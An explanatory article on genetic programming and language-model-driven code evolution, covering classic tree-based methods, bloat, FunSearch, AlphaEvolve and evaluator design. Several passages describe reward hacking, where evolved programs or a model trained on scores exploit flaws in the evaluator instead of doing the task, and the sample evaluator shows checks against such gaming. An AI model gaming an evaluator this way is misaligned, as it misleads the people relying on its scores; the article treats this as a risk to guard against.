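# Genetic programming and the evolution of code by language models: fitness tests, selection and the safety of self-modification

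## How programs are evolved

Genetic programming finds computer programs by breeding them. A computer starts with a collection of programs, usually random ones, runs each on a task and scores the results. It then makes new programs by altering and recombining those that scored well, scores the new ones, and repeats the process. People have to write the test, but they don't have to write the solution or know its form in advance. Researchers have worked on the method since the 1980s. Since 2023 they have increasingly used large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and code, to make the changes, and some have applied the method to the code of the system that runs it. Such self-modification raises safety questions that rarely came up in the older work on fitting curves and designing circuits. The basic loop is still much the same, and it is easiest to understand in its original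 form.

### The loop

*A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and McPhee, 2008) describes the method in a few steps. The computer first creates a *population*, the current set of programs from which it draws parents. Each is called a *candidate program*. An *evaluator*, the code and machinery that run the candidates, executes each one, and a *fitness function* turns its behaviour into a score. *Selection* is the rule that determines which programs become parents and which survive. *Variation operators* then make new programs from the parents. The two classic operators are *mutation*, which changes a randomly chosen part of one parent, and *crossover*, which combines parts of two. The new programs form the next generation, and the cycle repeats until a program scores well enough or the search reaches its generation limit. The computer then returns the best program it has found.

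Almost all the information that guides the search comes from the fitness function. Suppose an engineer wants an amplifier. The same building blocks (transistors, resistors, capacitors) could also make a circuit that suppresses low frequencies, so only the fitness score directs the search toward an amplifier. Poli and colleagues therefore treat the fitness function as the main, and often the only, way for users to specify what they want.

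Selection picks programs at random, giving fitter ones a higher chance of breeding. The best program of a generation may not be picked, and a poor one may be. Picking a poor program can be useful because it sometimes contains a good part.

Poli and colleagues recommend a population of at least 500 programs and note that most runs last between ten and fifty generations, with the most productive search coming early. Crossover traditionally produces about 90 per cent of the children, although an even split between crossover and mutation also seems to work well. A user who already has a decent program can add it to the starting population, but its descendants may displace all the other programs within a few generations, so users usually fill the whole starting population with copies or mutants of it.

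### Programs as trees

Most genetic programming stores programs as trees rather than as lines of text. In the tree for `x*x + x`, the plus sign sits at the top, with two branches below it: a multiplication sign with an `x` on either side, and a single `x`. The computer works out the lower branches first and passes their values upward. The inputs and constants at the ends of the branches are *terminals*, and the operations above them are *functions*. Together they make up the *primitive set*, which the user picks before the run and which limits what the search can find. With only the four arithmetic operations and a few whole numbers, for instance, a tree can approximate the exponential function but never equal it exactly.

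In *subtree crossover*, the most common kind of crossover, the computer picks a random node in each of two parents. It copies the first parent and, in the copy, replaces the chosen node and everything below it with a copy of the second parent's chosen node and everything below that. Both parents remain unchanged and can be used again. More than half the nodes in a typical tree are terminals, or leaves, so picking nodes with equal probability would mostly swap one leaf for another. John Koza, whose 1992 book made the method widely known, suggested choosing a function node 90 per cent of the time.

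*Subtree mutation* cuts a single parent in the same way and replaces the removed subtree with a new, randomly generated one. *Point mutation* replaces one primitive with another that takes the same number of arguments, such as `+` with `*`, and leaves the rest of the tree unchanged.

### A worked example

In this example, the target is x² + x, tested at x = −1, 0, 1 and 2, where the correct outputs are 0, 0, 2 and 6. The primitive set contains `+`, `*`, `x` and `1`. The fitness function adds up the absolute errors over the four inputs, so lower is better and zero is perfect. The population has three programs.

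| Candidate program | Error at −1 | Error at 0 | Error at 1 | Error at 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `x*x` | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| `x+x` | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| `x+1` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

All three programs tie, so selection favors none of them. Suppose it draws `x+x` as the first parent and `x*x` as the second. Crossover replaces one `x` in the first parent with the subtree rooted at the second parent's multiplication sign, which is the whole of `x*x`. The child, `x*x + x`, returns 0, 0, 2 and 6. Its error is zero, so the search ends.

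Each parent has three nodes, so there are nine possible pairs of cutting points. Two of the nine produce the answer, so the chance of success is two in nine if all nodes are equally likely to be picked. Four pairs swap an `x` for an `x` and give back `x+x`, one replaces the entire first parent with `x*x`, and the remaining two leave a lone `x`, whose error is 6. Koza's rule of thumb lowers the chance of success to 9 per cent, because in trees this small it picks both top nodes 81 per cent of the time, which merely copies the second parent. Mutation could make the same repair, but it would have to grow `x*x` from scratch. If each new node is equally likely to be any of the four primitives, the chance of picking one of the two `x`s in `x+x` and then growing `x*x` in its place is 1 in 96.

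Crossover did well because a useful piece already existed elsewhere in the population. Swapping the parents' roles can produce `(x+x)*x`, or 2x², which again has a total error of 4. Replacing an `x` in `x+x` with `x+1` gives 2x + 1, which is off by one at every input and also scores 4. Programs with quite different faults can thus have the same score, and the score does not show which of their parts are worth keeping. Crossover can also reach the answer by replacing an `x` in `x*x` with `x+1`, which gives `x*(x+1)`, a different tree with the same behaviour.

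In a similar but more pointed example, the target is x² + x + 1, measured at 21 points between −1 and 1. Among four random starting programs, the straight line x + 1 has the lowest error, 7.7, while x² + 1 has an error of 11.0 even though it contains the square that any exact solution needs. Crossing the two produces an exact solution after one generation. Poli and colleagues, who give this example, acknowledge that they contrived it and that a real run involves thousands of programs with no guarantee of an exact solution.

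### Why every part must fit every other part

The example ran smoothly because every piece takes in numbers and returns a number, so any subtree can go anywhere. Ordinary code lacks this flexibility. Changing one random character in a line of Python such as `return total / len(items)` will most likely produce a misspelled name or a syntax error, and the program will no longer run. Swapping random fragments between two such programs may put a list where the code needs a number, or introduce a variable that the receiving program never defined. In programs written for people, many lines depend on others far away, and a random edit usually breaks one of these dependencies.

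A few broken children would do no harm, since they would score badly and die out. But if nearly all the children break, they get the same terrible score, which leaves almost no differences for selection to act on.

Koza solved this by designing the language so that programs cannot break, a requirement he called *closure*. Its first part, *type consistency*, means that every function returns the same kind of value and accepts that kind in every argument position. An "if" normally needs a true-or-false condition, so when all values are numbers, designers replace it with a version that takes four numeric arguments: if a is less than b, return c; otherwise, return d. The second part, *evaluation safety*, means that no function may crash, whatever its inputs. Division by zero would crash, so genetic programming uses "protected" division, which returns 1 whenever the divisor is zero. This is mathematically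 wrong, but it keeps the program running and lets the search make the constant 1 by dividing `x` by itself.

Some systems allow several data types and restrict crossover and mutation to swaps that respect them. Others use a grammar to rule out malformed programs. Poli and colleagues are lukewarm about how useful such constraints are in general. The constraints can improve results on particular problems, but they can also forbid intermediate programs that a search would need to pass through to reach a solution.

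Closure ensures that a child runs, but not that it is useful. A cut near the top of a tree throws away most of what the parent computed. A program that contains loops may also never stop. Poli and Langdon analysed random programs in a very simple machine language and found that the chance of halting falls roughly as 1/√L, where L is the length of the program, so a program a hundred times longer is about a tenth as likely to finish. An evaluator that accepts programs with loops therefore needs a time limit.

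### Lines, stacks and graphs

Trees are the original and most common format, but there are others. In *linear* genetic programming, a candidate is a list of instructions that read from and write to numbered registers. With x stored in R0, the answer to the example takes two lines: R1 = R0 * R0, then R1 = R1 + R0. Crossover swaps stretches of the list. If the instructions are machine code, the computer can run them without an interpreter, which can make evaluation several orders of magnitude faster. *Stack-based* programs put intermediate values on a stack and take them off the top: push x, push x, multiply, push x, add. Lee Spector's language Push keeps a separate stack for each type of value, which solves the type problem without restricting the order of instructions. It also has a stack for code, where a program can place pieces of itself and rework them. Spector's system PushGP uses this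 to let programs construct their own crossover and produce their own offspring, a small early case of programs that control how they change. In a *graph*, several later steps can share one result. A single node for x can feed the multiplication twice and the addition once, whereas a tree needs three copies of x. Julian Miller's Cartesian genetic programming writes such a graph as a row of integers, in groups of three or four. One integer in each group names the operation, and the others show where its inputs come from. Cartesian systems have traditionally relied on mutation rather than crossover.

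### Bloat

Evolved programs tend to grow, whatever their format. In the early 1990s researchers noticed that the average size of programs in a population would stay fairly flat for some generations and then rise sharply, with no matching gain in fitness. They called this *bloat*. Poli and colleagues reserve the word for growth without a significant gain in fitness, since small random programs may have to get bigger before they can solve anything.

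If the example's primitive set includes subtraction, a program can contain code that has no effect. In `x*x + x + (x−x)*S`, the bracket is always zero, so the subtree S can be any size without changing the program's output. It is harder to explain why evolution *favours* such padding. One theory is that padding protects a program's descendants, because a cut inside S does no harm, whereas a cut inside `x*x` probably ruins the child. Another is that inactive code tends to sit low in the tree, in small subtrees, so crossover can replace one of these subtrees without changing fitness, and the replacement is larger on average. A third is that the mix of good and bad programs stops changing beyond a certain size. Since there are vastly more long programs than short ones, a search that moves at random among equally fit programs will drift towards the long ones.

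An equation due to Poli and McPhee narrows the options. For any subtree crossover that treats its two parents symmetrically, the expected average size in the next generation is

E[μ(t+1)] = Σ ℓ · p(ℓ, t),

where μ is the average program size, t is the generation, ℓ runs over all sizes, and p(ℓ, t) is the probability that selection picks a program of size ℓ. Crossover itself has dropped out. It removes as much code as it inserts, on average, so any change in average size must come from selection. If half the population has 3 nodes and half has 7, the average is 5. Let selection pick the larger programs 60 per cent of the time and the expected average rises to 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 7 = 5.4.

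Dignum and Poli offer an explanation for why selection would prefer larger programs when the extra code does nothing. They argue that crossover leaves the average size unchanged but produces many tiny programs, including lots of single nodes, which can hardly ever solve a real problem. Selection discards these, so the survivors are larger than average, and the next round of crossover produces more tiny programs. This fits the equation well, though Poli helped to develop the theory and write the book that presents it. According to the book, no single explanation of bloat is generally accepted.

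Bloat slows the search, makes the resulting programs hard to read and may make them generalise badly, so practitioners try to limit it whether or not they can explain it. The obvious remedy is a hard limit on size, but many systems replace an oversized child with a copy of its parent. Parents near the limit are then copied unusually often, and the population fills with programs close to the limit. A more common remedy is *parsimony pressure*, which subtracts c × ℓ from each program's fitness, where ℓ is its size and c is a small constant. (When fitness is an error, as in the example, the penalty is added instead.) The penalty changes what the search rewards, so the user still has to check the original score to know whether a program has solved the problem.

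### From Turing to Koza

Alan Turing had most of the idea of evolving programs by 1948, when he listed "genetical or evolutionary search" among three routes to machine intelligence. Two years later he compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes to it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, points out that Turing imagined neither a population nor anything like sexual recombination. John Holland's 1975 book on genetic algorithms used a population and combinations of genes. Others then extended the approach towards programs, when Stephen Smith evolved sets of if–then rules in 1980 and Richard Forsyth evolved logical expressions in 1981.

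Nichael Cramer introduced trees to program evolution in 1985, in a paper that Langdon summarises in his bibliography of the field. Cramer first designed a language called JB, in which a program was a list of statements that could call one another, but crossover did not work well on it. In a second language, TB, he wrote out each called statement in full at the point of the call, which turned the list into a tree, and he changed crossover so that it exchanged subtrees. The task was to find a program that multiplies two numbers, and evolution found one 72 per cent more often than a control sample. Cramer also had to use the score to keep programs from growing too large and cut off runs that went on too long, two problems that the field still has.

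Koza's 1992 book, *Genetic Programming*, claimed that virtually every problem in artificial intelligence and machine learning can be recast as a search for a computer program, and that genetic programming can carry out that search successfully. The first claim is nearly true by definition, so the second matters more. Koza left mutation out of his early experiments to show that crossover did better than random search. In several later comparisons, however, mutation did as well as crossover or better, and Sean Luke and Lee Spector concluded that the result depends on the problem and on the details of the system.

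By 2010 Koza could list 76 results that he counted as "human-competitive". A result qualifies if it meets any one of eight criteria, such as matching or improving on a patented invention, being publishable as new science, or competing well against human entrants in a contest. Some of the entries are impressive. In 1996 Koza's group rediscovered an electronic filter design that George Campbell had patented in 1917, and in 2002 he and two colleagues evolved rules for tuning industrial controllers that outperformed the standard ones and earned them a patent in 2005. Other entries are less impressive, such as a soccer program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written entries at the 1998 RoboCup. Koza compiled the list himself, and much of it is his own work. The list is good evidence that the method can produce real inventions, but it does not show how many attempts failed.

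### What held the method back

The results were mostly things like circuits, antennas, controllers and formulas, not everyday software. Poli and colleagues say that people do not typically use genetic programming to evolve code in the general-purpose languages that programmers write in. People instead use small languages made for the problem, because closure is attainable in them and the search space is manageable.

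Computing time was another limit. The amount of computation in a project is roughly the product of the number of runs, generations per run, population size, average program size and number of test inputs. A single run of 50 generations, with 1,000 programs of 100 nodes each and 100 test inputs, requires 500 million node evaluations. Koza found that the number and intricacy of human-competitive results broadly followed the growth in available computing power. This suggests that faster computers would bring further progress, but also that past progress came more from hardware than from improvements in the search itself.

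More computing power helps little with problems that give no partial credit. For example, a recursive program, one that calls itself, needs both a correct stopping case and a correct recursive step. A candidate with only a correct stopping case may score no better than one with neither. Selection then has no basis for keeping that candidate until mutation produces a correct recursive step.

Mutation changes programs at random. It does not take into account what a parent program is for, that a variable called `total` should hold a sum, or the code that people have already written. Language models replaced this random mutation. Given a parent program in an ordinary language such as Python, a model proposes a change informed by the human code in its training data, and that change is much more likely than a random one to run and to serve some purpose. The population, the evaluator and selection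 kept the same roles.

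## Language models as the source of code changes

A language model trained on code predicts how a file continues. It assigns a probability to each possible next fragment given the text so far, picks one and repeats. People wrote most of the code it learned from, and most of that code runs, so the model is unlikely to leave a bracket unclosed or misspell a name. If someone asks it for a better version of `return total / len(items)`, it may well add a check for an empty list, because programmers often do.

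Language models are also good at making coordinated edits. Once a model has renamed a variable on one line, it is likely to use the new name on later lines. Random mutation picks each edit independently, so all the necessary edits must occur by chance.

### Learning from programmers' edits

*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) used a language model as the mutation operator in genetic programming. Its method, ELM, relied on a *diff model*. A diff describes a change to a file as lines removed and lines added. When programmers save a change to a shared repository such as GitHub, they attach a commit message, a short note about what the change is for. The model was trained to predict the diff from the file and the commit message. Only its errors on the diff counted towards the training loss, which encouraged it to learn editing instead of memorising files.

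During the search, ELM used the commit message as the instruction for each mutation. It chose at random among three messages, which described a change to the main function (40 per cent of the time), a change to its parameters (30 per cent) or a small change (30 per cent).

A simple repair test compared the diff model with conventional mutation. The program to be repaired was supposed to add four input bits and return the remainder after division by two, for instance with `(a + b + c + d) % 2`. The researchers introduced up to five bugs, first misnaming the four variables one by one and then changing the 2 to a 3. Each operator had to fix all the bugs in a single step. The success rate of conventional mutation fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and it never fixed all five in 100,000 attempts. The diff model could fix all five, although it had only 300 million parameters, which was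 small even then. Its success rate barely fell with each extra misnamed variable and dropped mainly at the fifth bug, which was of a different kind.

Random mutation fails here because it has to correct all five bugs at once. If a random edit has a one-in-twenty chance of correcting any given bug, and the bugs are independent, the chance of correcting all five together is one in 3.2 million. Selection can't reward the repairs one at a time, because a Python program with one undefined name crashes just like a program with four. The test somewhat favors the language model, since parity functions are a standard exercise and its training data may well have contained correct ones.

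ELM's main experiment evolved programs that described two-dimensional walking robots made of masses and springs, and the model's training data contained no such programs. The model made more useful changes when a program built its robot through a small Python class, with methods such as `add_joint` and `add_muscle`, than when it filled in a table of joints and muscles directly. The class looked more like ordinary Python, which made the unfamiliar problem manageable for the model.

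Lehman and colleagues also found that they didn't need a special diff model. On the parity test, general code models did better when the researchers gave them an editing instruction or a carefully designed prompt. Most later systems also prompt general models this way.

### The pull towards familiar code

The training that makes a model's changes plausible also draws them towards common forms. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) measured this in *Mutation Without Variation* by having models mutate a program 300 times in a row. They kept every valid result, good or bad, so any loss of variety had to come from the model and its prompt rather than from selection.

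The programs were written in a small language made for steering an agent around a grid. Gurkan and colleagues counted distinct programs and distinct *skeletons*, meaning a program's structure without its details. For example, `IF(IS_WALL(FORWARD), TURN_LEFT, MOVE_FORWARD)` has the same skeleton as a program that checks for a hazard on the right and then turns right or does nothing.

The model's median chain visited about ten distinct program skeletons in 300 steps, while classical subtree mutation visited about 143 from the same starting programs. In 87 per cent of the model's chains, fewer than 20 skeletons appeared, so more than 93 per cent of the mutations in those chains returned to an earlier structure. One typical chain alternated between two programs for most of its length.

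The wording of the prompt had a large effect on the results. Over 30 runs, the instruction "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" produced an average of 1.7 skeletons, while "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" produced 140, about as many as random mutation. Some prompts with nearly the same meaning gave very different results, so a user can't reliably predict which wording will keep a search from stalling. Results also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs, all with the same skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning switched on produced up to 225 skeletons.

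The comparison between models is weak because each ran only once with each of four prompts. The language was also tiny and unlike most of what the models had trained on, and two programs with the same skeleton can behave quite differently. A real search has selection and a store of varied programs to counteract the narrowing. Still, the result explains why designers choose so carefully what to put in the prompt and which proposals to keep.

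### FunSearch

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) presented FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to write only one small function. The researchers used it to search for large *cap sets*, among other problems. Cap sets are defined on an n-dimensional grid with three positions along each axis. A cap set is a collection of grid points with no three in a line, including lines that wrap around the edges. Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be.

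The researchers wrote most of the program themselves. It gives every point a priority, sorts the points by priority and adds each to the set in turn unless it would complete a line. FunSearch evolves only the function `priority`, which at first returns zero for every point. Any version of `priority` that runs and returns a number leads to a valid cap set, though perhaps a small one. The fixed code thus partly serves the same purpose as Koza's closure requirement for trees. FunSearch discards any candidate that crashes, exceeds its time or memory limit or produces an invalid output.

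FunSearch gives the model a simple prompt. It draws two earlier versions of the function from its database, favouring high scores, and puts the weaker one first. It renames them `priority_v0` and `priority_v1`, then adds the opening line of a function called `priority_v2`. The model writes the rest of that function. Human programmers usually number versions in order of improvement, so the format suggests that the third version should be better than the second.

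Showing the model two programs also lets it combine them, much as crossover does, but without cutting either one at a random point. Hemberg, Moskal and O'Reilly (2024), in *Evolving Code with A Large Language Model*, generalised the idea with a version of genetic programming whose evolutionary operators are prompts to a model. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that two programs in the prompt worked better than one, and that adding more helped little. The evidence is thin on one of their test problems, where the normal system found a complete solution in two of five runs and the single-program version did so in one of five.

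The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* tests the language model's contribution to FunSearch by replacing the model with hand-designed random mutations and keeping the rest of the system. The mutations inserted new calculations, deleted old ones and swapped operations. The test problem, a relative of the cap set problem, required a set of 3,003 vectors. With its usual model, FunSearch found the complete set in two of five runs, after about two million programs. With random mutations, every run was still at least 240 vectors short after more than 50 million programs.

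The random version also had a good deal of help from the researchers, who tuned its mutations so that it could in principle reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs, and who kept discovering operations they had forgotten to include. It still did better than they had expected, which suggests that the fixed program structure and the evolutionary process also contributed to the results.

FunSearch didn't need an especially strong model. It usually used Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 with extra training on code, which the researchers chose for its speed. StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters, did slightly worse and never found the full set, but still found sets large enough to beat the previous mathematical record. Two million samples from StarCoder would take about two days on 15 graphics processors and five ordinary servers, at an estimated cost of $800 to $1,400, or less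 than a tenth of a cent per program. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that the model hardly used the context of the problem and served mainly as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs with an occasional good idea.

The language model's bias towards human-like code may have helped FunSearch. In a smaller version of the vector problem, fewer than 1 per cent of complete solutions are symmetric, yet all three runs that found a complete solution found a symmetric one. Symmetric solutions need less code to describe, and people tend to write code that exploits such regularities. FunSearch also favours shorter programs when it samples parents, so the model's training is only part of the explanation.

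### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) extended FunSearch from single functions to whole programs. AlphaEvolve is an *evolutionary coding agent*, a system in which language models propose code changes, an evaluator scores them and a selection rule determines what to build on.

The user supplies a working program and an evaluation function that scores it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), an account of how people work with AlphaEvolve, lists a problem statement in ordinary language as another input and notes that the first program is typically naive. Special comments in the code mark the start and end of each editable region. The system may change anything inside these regions. The code outside them stays fixed and connects the evolving parts to the evaluator. A program can have several editable regions, so one change can alter, say, both a neural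 network and the procedure that trains it.

Each cycle begins with the database, which supplies a parent program and a few others as inspiration. A component called the prompt sampler combines these with their scores, the user's background material and instructions for the format of the answer. The background can include equations, code or whole research papers. Here is a short invented prompt for a packing problem:

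```text
Task: Pack items into as few bins as possible. Each bin holds 10 units.
Items arrive one at a time. Put each one into the bin with the highest
priority among those with enough space. The oldest bin wins a tie.
If no bin has enough space, open a new one.
Score: minus the number of bins used over both tests.

Earlier program, score -6:
def priority(item, space):
    return space

Current program, score -5:
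def priority(item, space):
    return 0

Feedback: With items 5, 7, 3, 5, the 3 went into the first bin,
so the last 5 needed a third bin.

Suggest one change to the current program. Give the lines to remove
and the lines to add.
```

The model might answer with this diff:

```diff
 def priority(item, space):
-    return 0
+    return -(space - item)
```

The new rule puts each item in the bin where it leaves the least space, so the 3 now goes in with the 7, and the last 5 joins the first. If the second test is 7, 5, 3, 5, the rule packs each of the two sets into two bins and scores −4. No program can do better, because each set fills two bins exactly. A model has probably learned this rule from textbooks, which call it "best fit", whereas random mutation could find it only by chance.

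AlphaEvolve uses a slightly different format, in which the model quotes the exact lines it is replacing and then gives the new ones. One answer can contain several of these edits. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, the parent program is an image classifier with three processing blocks. The model writes a short explanation of why a larger network might help, then adds three more blocks in one edit and changes the training method in another.

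AlphaEvolve applies the edits to the parent and sends the resulting child to the evaluator. The evaluator usually runs small, quick tests first, so that broken programs use little computing time. AlphaEvolve then stores the child with its scores and outputs in the database, which combines separate subpopulations with niches to keep the programs varied. The child can appear in later prompts as a parent or as inspiration. Many of these cycles run at once, so a slow evaluation need not hold up the others.

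Changes build up over many cycles. To find faster ways of multiplying matrices, AlphaEvolve started with a standard optimisation program and made it much more elaborate over 15 mutations. It changed the optimiser, the starting values and the loss function, which measures the program's error. It also added new settings, such as the amount of random noise, and listed each one in a separate part of the file that controls which values the program tries. Adding a setting in only one of the two places would have been useless or would have crashed the program.

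### From millions of samples to thousands

Novikov and colleagues summarise the differences from FunSearch roughly as follows.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Evolving code | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Language models | Small, with no benefit from larger ones | Frontier models, with better results from stronger ones |
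| Prompt | Earlier programs only | Earlier programs, background and feedback |
| Time to evaluate a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many accelerators |

The lower sample count allows tests that use much more computation. AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing to test a single candidate. Testing a million candidates this way would take 100 million hours, or more than 11,000 years on a single machine.

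A stronger model seems to help AlphaEvolve more than FunSearch, probably largely because their prompts differ. FunSearch gave its model two short functions and little else, so there was not much for a better model to understand. AlphaEvolve's prompts can include an explanation of the problem, results from earlier tests and relevant papers, and a stronger model can make better use of this information.

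Novikov and colleagues tested some of these changes on the matrix problem by removing them one at a time. Results, averaged over three runs, got worse when they used only a small model, left the background out of the prompt, or let the system edit only the loss function. The tests support each feature separately, but they don't show which ones reduced the number of samples from millions to thousands. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve also worked on different problems, so their sample counts are not a controlled comparison.

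The 2025 results came from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* states that the commercial version now uses Gemini 3.8 Flash by default and will switch to Gemini 4 Argon for experiments created from 26 October 2026. The reference recommends no more than 50 files and about 4,000 to 5,000 lines of code in total, because the model's changes get worse beyond that. For the same reason, it recommends keeping background material below 200,000 tokens (the short fragments in which models process text). An experiment generates 100 programs by default, and users can request up to 100,000.

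### Edits, rewrites and the choice of model

A diff requires less text than a full rewrite when a program is long. To change ten lines of a 500-line file, the model writes only the old and new versions of those lines, and perhaps a little surrounding code, and the rest of the file stays the same. But the quoted lines must match the file exactly, or the system can't apply the change. A full rewrite avoids this problem and makes it easier to reorganise a program, but the model may also drop or alter something that worked. AlphaEvolve therefore uses diffs for larger programs and can ask for a full rewrite when the code is very short or needs replacing completely. The choice also affects how easily a search leads to *reward hacking*, where a program gets a high score through a flaw in the evaluator without doing the intended task.

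The choice between one model and several depends partly on cost. Google DeepMind (2025) describes using the faster Flash model to explore many ideas and the stronger Pro model to provide deeper suggestions. Google Cloud lets users combine at most two models and set the share of requests each receives. In one of its examples, 90% of requests go to the cheaper model. Users must set these shares in advance, although the better mixture may depend on the problem and how far the search has progressed.

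ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system that the company Sakana AI released in 2025, adjusts the mix of language models during a run. It sends more requests to models whose changes have improved on the parent programs. It still sends some to the others, whose results may improve by chance or because the problem comes to suit them better. ShinkaEvolve can therefore favour a cheap model for as long as its changes keep producing improvements.

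ShinkaEvolve also rejects near-duplicates before running them. It converts each new program into a list of numbers that reflects its content and compares that list with those of existing programs. If two are too similar, it can ask a language model whether the difference is meaningful, and it tries again if the answer is no. This directly addresses the kind of repetition that Gurkan and colleagues measured, and it saves the most time when programs are slow to evaluate. However, the filter may reject a useful change, because a one-character edit can fix a serious bug while leaving the program almost identical to its parent. Sakana AI reported a record-setting arrangement of 26 circles in a square after only 150 samples, but one easily scored geometry problem is weak evidence of how the method would do elsewhere.

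It is hard to tell which of these choices matters most. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another open-source system and compares it with ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, an open reimplementation of AlphaEvolve, using matched settings and budgets. CodeEvolve did better than both on six of nine problems. The matched budgets make this comparison fairer than most, but CodeEvolve's own developers ran it, and the three systems differ in too many ways to attribute the result to any single design choice.

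### Written feedback and changing strategies

From a score, the model can learn how well a program did but not why. In the packing example, it can infer from −5 only that some test used an extra bin. The sentence about the misplaced 3 identifies the decision that caused the problem, and a language model can act on it. Conventional genetic programming couldn't use such a sentence because its mutation operators couldn't interpret text.

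GEPA, a method that Lakshya Agrawal and colleagues introduced in 2025, relies mainly on written feedback to improve candidates. It was designed chiefly to improve the prompts of AI systems but can also work on code. GEPA runs a candidate on a few examples and records what happened, including the system's intermediate reasoning and any error messages. A language model then uses this record to diagnose problems and propose a revision. The search keeps candidates that do best on different examples, so that it can draw on several partial successes.

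Agrawal and colleagues found that GEPA did up to 20 per cent better than a standard reinforcement learning method while running the system up to 35 times less often. This is good evidence that a detailed record contains information that a single score leaves out. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of written feedback within an evolutionary search, though, because the two methods differ in many other ways. Unlike a bare score, feedback can also lead the model to blame a failure on the wrong cause, and it may then spend many attempts fixing the wrong part of the program.

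AlphaEvolve's prompts can show a program's output next to its scores. Google Cloud's version also accepts short written notes from the user's evaluator, such as a warning that a program has become slower on large inputs. Google Cloud recommends no more than ten notes per program.

A search can also change its own prompts. AlphaEvolve sometimes chooses at random between alternative wordings that the user supplies, which is a sensible precaution given how much wording affected the chains that Gurkan and colleagues studied. It can also have a model write new instructions and then evolve them in a separate database. Results on the matrix problem were worse without these evolved instructions.

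EvoX, from 2026, extends the idea to the whole search strategy. Most systems fix in advance how they choose earlier programs and what kinds of changes they request. EvoX evolves these rules alongside the programs and replaces them when progress slows. For example, requesting completely different approaches may help early in a run, while small refinements of the best program may work better later. EvoX reports better results than several systems with fixed strategies, including GEPA and ShinkaEvolve, on most of the tasks tried. But judging a strategy is harder than judging a program. Improvements tend to come in bursts, so a good strategy may look useless for a while, and a poor one may get credit for an improvement that was already easy to find.

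### Training the model during the search

In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, the language model never changes. The system stores everything it learns during a run in the database, which influences the model only through the prompt. The alternative is to update the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its output, so that good changes become more likely even without examples in the prompt.

Lehman and colleagues did a simple version of this with ELM in 2022. After a first set of runs, they trained the diff model further on the changes the search had accepted. A much higher proportion of the new model's diffs could be applied and run, and the search found better and more varied robots. In preliminary tests, further rounds brought diminishing returns.

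Newer systems train the model during the search, usually by reinforcement learning. The model writes a batch of programs, the evaluator scores them, and a training step raises the probability of the successful ones and lowers that of the others. Novikov and colleagues mentioned earlier work of this kind by Anja Surina and colleagues, but considered it unclear how much such training would help at AlphaEvolve's scale.

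ThetaEvolve, which Yiping Wang and colleagues presented in 2025, applied the approach to some of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. It uses a single small model in place of AlphaEvolve's mixture of models, and it penalises answers that repeat existing programs. With an open model of 8 billion parameters, it improved on the best known results for two problems. Wang and colleagues also ran the system without updating the model's weights. Updating them gave better results with both models and on all four problems they compared. The trained models also made faster progress on problems that were not used in their training, so they had apparently learned something general about improving programs.

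*Learning to Discover at Test Time*, a 2026 paper by Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues, trains a model to find one excellent program, which is all a search needs, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average score. Suppose one model always scores 0.6, while another scores 0.9 a tenth of the time and 0.2 otherwise. The second averages only 0.27, but in 100 attempts it will almost certainly produce a program that scores 0.9. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore give extra weight to the highest-scoring programs and spend more of the search on the most promising ones. Using an open model with about 120 billion parameters, they report new best results on almost all the problems they attempted, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem.

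That is cheap for a new mathematical result, but prompting an existing model avoids the training cost altogether. Training also requires access to the weights, which companies don't release for most of the strongest models, so users often have to choose between training a weaker model on the problem and prompting a stronger one. Repeated training on successful programs may also make the model's output less varied, and Gurkan and colleagues found plenty of repetition even in models without such training. The training step receives only the score, so the model can learn to exploit a flaw in the evaluator as readily as it learns to solve the problem.

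## Measuring the fitness of a program

The score guides the whole search, so writing the evaluator is a large part of the user's work. A mistake in the evaluator can distort every later choice of parent programs.

### From code to score

Take the packing problem again, but let the candidate do all the packing instead of only ranking the bins. It receives a list of items and returns a list of bins. A simple evaluator might look like this:

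```python
def evaluate(candidate):
    if not compiles(candidate):
        return -10000, "Syntax error"
    total = 0
    for items in tests:
        bins = run_in_sandbox(candidate, items, seconds=5, megabytes=200)
        if bins is None:
            return -10000, "Crashed, or exceeded a limit"
        if sorted(contents(bins)) != sorted(items):
            return -10000, "Lost or added an item"
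        if any(sum(b) > 10 for b in bins):
            return -10000, "Overfilled a bin"
        total += len(bins)
    return -total, f"Used {total} bins"
```

The program first has to compile. The evaluator then runs it in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what running code can read, change or contact, and stops it if it takes more than five seconds or too much memory. Next, the evaluator checks that no items are missing and that no bin is over capacity. Without these checks, a program could score 0 by returning no bins, or −2 by putting each test's items into a single bin, and both scores beat the best legitimate score of −4. Finally, the evaluator counts the bins itself, because a number supplied by the program could be wrong.

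Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* recommends a similar order. The harness rejects malformed or unsafe programs before running them, then tests whether the rest work correctly, and finally measures their performance. It returns an overall score, the separate scores and penalties used to calculate it, and text such as error logs.

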